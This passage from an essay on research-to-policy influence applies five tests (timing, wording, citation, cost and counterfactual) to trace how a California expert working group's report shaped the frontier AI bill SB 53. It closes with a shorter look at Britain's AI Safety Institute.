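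Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, criticise the common picture of a single decision-maker who starts with a question, then finds, weighs and applies the research. That picture does not fit California's SB 53, for example, where a senator, his sponsors, committee staff, a governor and several trade groups all used the same report, often for opposite purposes.

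Conceptual use is the hardest to prove. At the July 2025 hearing that CalMatters transcribed, Senator Wiener described SB 53 as a bill about transparency and not about liability, which had been central to SB 1047. This does not show that the working group changed his mind, because he had given up on liability before the group released its public draft. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is the obvious reason. AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) describes the bill as it stood on 5 March, 13 days before the draft, when it dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster.

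### Five tests of influence

The tests work best on one provision at a time, because parts of the same law can have different origins. For each piece of evidence, the question to ask is how likely it would be if nobody had read the review. More exactly, the evidence multiplies the odds that the review mattered by this ratio:

probability of the evidence if the review mattered ÷ probability of the evidence if it did not

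If the evidence is equally likely whether or not the review mattered, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. If it is ten times as likely when the review mattered, even odds become ten to one, a probability of about 91%. Nobody can measure these ratios precisely, but a rough guess is enough to show which evidence deserves attention.

Dates are the first thing to check because they can rule out influence. The whistleblower rules and CalCompute, the computing cluster, were in SB 53 before the draft report was public, so they did not come from the report. Sometimes a bill influences a review instead. One of the bill's sponsors told the July hearing that the Little Hoover Commission had made CalCompute its top recommendation on AI, but the commission was endorsing an idea Wiener had already put into SB 1047.

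Dates are much weaker evidence of influence. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists four sets of amendments between 8 July and 5 September, all after the final report. But Wiener reminded the committee that he had been waiting for the report and had said so earlier in the year. He seems to have meant the final version, since the bill still had only its original two parts on 27 March, nine days after the draft report came out (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025). Anything he wanted to add would therefore have appeared after June, wherever he got the idea. This makes the timing of SB 53's amendments about as likely without the report's influence as with it, a likelihood ratio close to 1.

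Matching words are better evidence, particularly in the sections that impose duties. They show that a drafter worked from the review, or that the wording in both texts came from a third. In a letter reproduced by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), the sponsors wrote that some required parts of a company's safety protocol mirrored the Californian report and others mirrored the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which the report cites. A drafter could have taken the parts that mirrored the index directly from it. A lack of matching words proves little, because drafters routinely turn other people's ideas into legal language.

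Citations are less reliable evidence that a review changed a law. Encode AI (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, announced in July that the amendments would "codify" the working group's recommendations. That month the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill incorporated "major provisions and recommendations" from the group. By September, after the cuts, the committee (2025) wrote only that it incorporated "some" of them. Wiener needed the governor's signature, so he had a strong reason to cite the governor's own experts whether or not they had influenced the bill. A citation is therefore useful mainly for showing where to look for a review's influence.

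The reader should also check that the cited provision is still in the bill. In the letter that Senate staff printed that September, the sponsors credited the report for a provision letting the Attorney General update the definition of a covered developer. But legislators had removed that provision on 5 September, in the version of the bill that the staff were analysing.

A fourth test is whether legislators accepted advice that went against powerful interests. If they take only the parts that no one powerful opposes, they may be looking for justification. The safe harbor for outside researchers would have cost little money, but developers would have lost some control over who tests their models, and it never got into the bill. The test can be unfair to a review whose best advice didn't threaten anyone powerful. It can also miss influence that did not last. The report helped to change the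 bill when Wiener accepted annual audits in July, but legislators dropped them by September, so they did not become law.

The last test is to ask what would probably have happened without the review. The answer is partly guesswork, but it helps to compare the law with an earlier bill by the same author and with a similar bill from somewhere that could not have used the review. For SB 53, these are SB 1047 and the original version of New York's RAISE Act, which its author introduced before the Californian draft was public. Like SB 53, the New York bill had safety protocols and incident reporting. In September the committee listed what SB 53 had that the New York bill lacked, including a public report with each new model, an internal reporting channel and a yearly review of the definitions. Those provisions are the places to look for the working group's contribution.

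Even some of these had earlier versions. According to Inside Global Tech, SB 1047 would have required developers to send the Attorney General a statement assessing potential critical harms within 30 days of using or releasing a model. The idea of a report on each model therefore already existed, and the newer part was publishing it at release.

### A strong case and a weak one

Two provisions about which companies the law covers give very different results. One lists the criteria that the Department of Technology must consider in its yearly review of the definitions. The other is the revenue test, now $500 million, that determines which developers have the heaviest duties.

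| Test | Criteria for updating definitions | Revenue test |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Added after the report; SB 1047 allowed updates, but these criteria have no known counterpart there | Added after the report, and nine days or less after Anthropic proposed a similar test |
| Wording | Same three ideas in the same order | No match |
| Citation | Sponsors wrote that the bill used "the same factors described in the report" | Committee staff cited the report's doubts about using compute alone |
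| Cost | Almost none | Spares smaller companies the heaviest duties |
| Without the report | Probably an updating clause with different criteria | Probably some financial test anyway |

Three of the department's criteria (early notice, simplicity and outside checks) follow the three that Bommasani and colleagues gave for choosing a threshold. The enacted text that AGORA reproduces also uses their phrase "external verifiability", which is unusual enough to identify them as the source.

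Chance is a poor explanation for this list. Two commenters on the draft had proposed four other criteria, so drafters had at least seven to choose from. Someone who picked three of the seven at random, in random order, would have a 1 in 210 chance of producing the same list (7 × 6 × 5 = 210). A coincidence is more likely than that, because drafters don't choose at random and another expert might also have picked these sensible criteria, but the report is still almost certainly the source. The clause is minor, however, because it governs advice that legislators are free to ignore.

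The revenue threshold passes the two weakest tests of influence, timing and citation, but does badly on the rest. The report's advice on company size was mixed, and the original figure of $100 million came from Anthropic, which had published it on 7 July. SB 1047 had already included a financial threshold, based on training cost. The report gave legislators a good reason to add a second threshold alongside compute, but the choice of revenue, and of both figures, came from elsewhere. If legislators had followed the working group's reasoning, the second threshold would more likely have been based on what a model can do or how many people use it.

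### Rival explanations for SB 53

Newsom had already promised to act. He wrote in his veto message that "safety protocols must be adopted", and rejecting a second, milder bill would have been awkward. This makes it much less surprising that he signed a bill, but it doesn't explain that bill's contents, because one with only whistleblower protections and CalCompute might have satisfied him too. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) describes safety advocates' disappointment that Wiener's early bill had no reporting or auditing requirements. Newsom's promise is also hard to separate from the report, since he commissioned it on the day of the veto.

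The best rival explanation for SB 53's contents is that they came from SB 1047. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) lists safety protocols, risk assessments, annual audits, incident reports within 72 hours and CalCompute. SB 53 included all of these at some point in 2025, though it allowed 15 days for incident reports. Sponsors and committee staff both traced the incident reporting system to the working group, but it too came largely from SB 1047. The group's most visible addition was voluntary incident reporting by members of the public.

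Inheritance doesn't explain the timing. Wiener had all this material in January but left most of it out until July, after the governor's experts had recommended something similar. This suggests that the report affected when these ideas returned more than their content.

Companies' existing practices also made the law easier to pass. According to one of the law's findings, the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice. The California Governor's Office (2025) also said that companies would have to explain how their frameworks incorporated "industry-consensus best practices". Legislators were partly writing into law what the largest companies already did, and the report had described those practices. But the companies' voluntary practices can't explain why the state made them compulsory. Anthropic's letter of support gave a reason for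 doing so, which was that without a law, competition might tempt developers to disclose less.

Anthropic's formal support came too late to explain most of the bill's text. The last major amendments were made on 5 September, but the company is missing from the Senate's list of supporters, checked on 9 September, and first appears on the Assembly committee's list two days later. Its July proposal clearly mattered to the revenue test, and its endorsement may have reassured Newsom that the industry was divided. Lobbying by the bill's opponents is a good explanation for what legislators removed between July and September, but a poor one for what they had put in.

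Republicans in Congress had tried to use President Trump's spending bill to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, a week before Wiener expanded SB 53. Wiener told the July hearing that some companies had helped to push the moratorium, that Congress was doing "literally nothing", and that this made it more important for California to act. The fight probably made Democrats in Sacramento more eager to pass a law, and the Senate vote removed the risk that the moratorium would void a new law within months.

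The moratorium explains SB 53's urgency better than its content, although federal politics may have influenced the text. The Office of Emergency Services can let a developer meet the law's incident reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule. That clause could be a response to Washington. It could equally come from TechNet, which had told the hearing that incident reporting might be better coordinated nationally, or from the working group, which wanted states to avoid duplicating other governments' requirements. The clause fits all three explanations, so it can't show which is correct.

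### Was the working group political cover?

On a more cynical view, the working group mainly gave politicians an excuse. Newsom could veto SB 1047 without seeming indifferent to the danger, then sign a law with much of the same content a year later without seeming to reverse himself. Wiener could present old provisions as expert advice. The report endorsed no bill, so it could not embarrass either of them. The legislature praised the group in the law but left out most of its demanding advice on independent testing.

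Much of this is probably right, but it doesn't fit what happened in July. Committee staff used the report to demand more than Wiener had offered, including disclosure of the thresholds at which companies consider a model dangerous. That requirement stayed in the enacted law. If staff had wanted only political cover for a settled compromise, they would not have used the report to make the compromise harder to pass. Drafters also followed the report closely on a list of criteria that needed no political cover, since most voters will never hear of it.

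Political cover can affect whether a law passes, which the cynical view overlooks. A governor who has vetoed a bill needs a reason to sign a similar one, and a senator whose bill was vetoed needs to know which parts are safe to reintroduce. If the report supplied both, it helped to create the law even where it changed no clause. Without the report, SB 53 would most likely have remained a bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute in 2025, and transparency rules would have come later, perhaps copied from New York. This effect is larger than the matching wording suggests, but it is also less certain.

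### The same tests in Britain

The British discussion paper fails the timing test for the AI Safety Institute's creation, because Sunak announced the paper and the institute in the same speech. He would almost certainly have founded the institute without the paper.

The evidence of the paper's influence is stronger for what the institute studied, since the institute adopted the paper's three areas of risk. That is instrumental use, but a weak form of it, because a new testing body has to divide up its subject somehow. Sunak argued that Britain should understand AI before writing laws about it, and the paper's call for more research supported him. This is close to a textbook case of using unfinished research as a reason to wait, but he may also have sincerely believed the argument, and none of the five tests can show whether he did.
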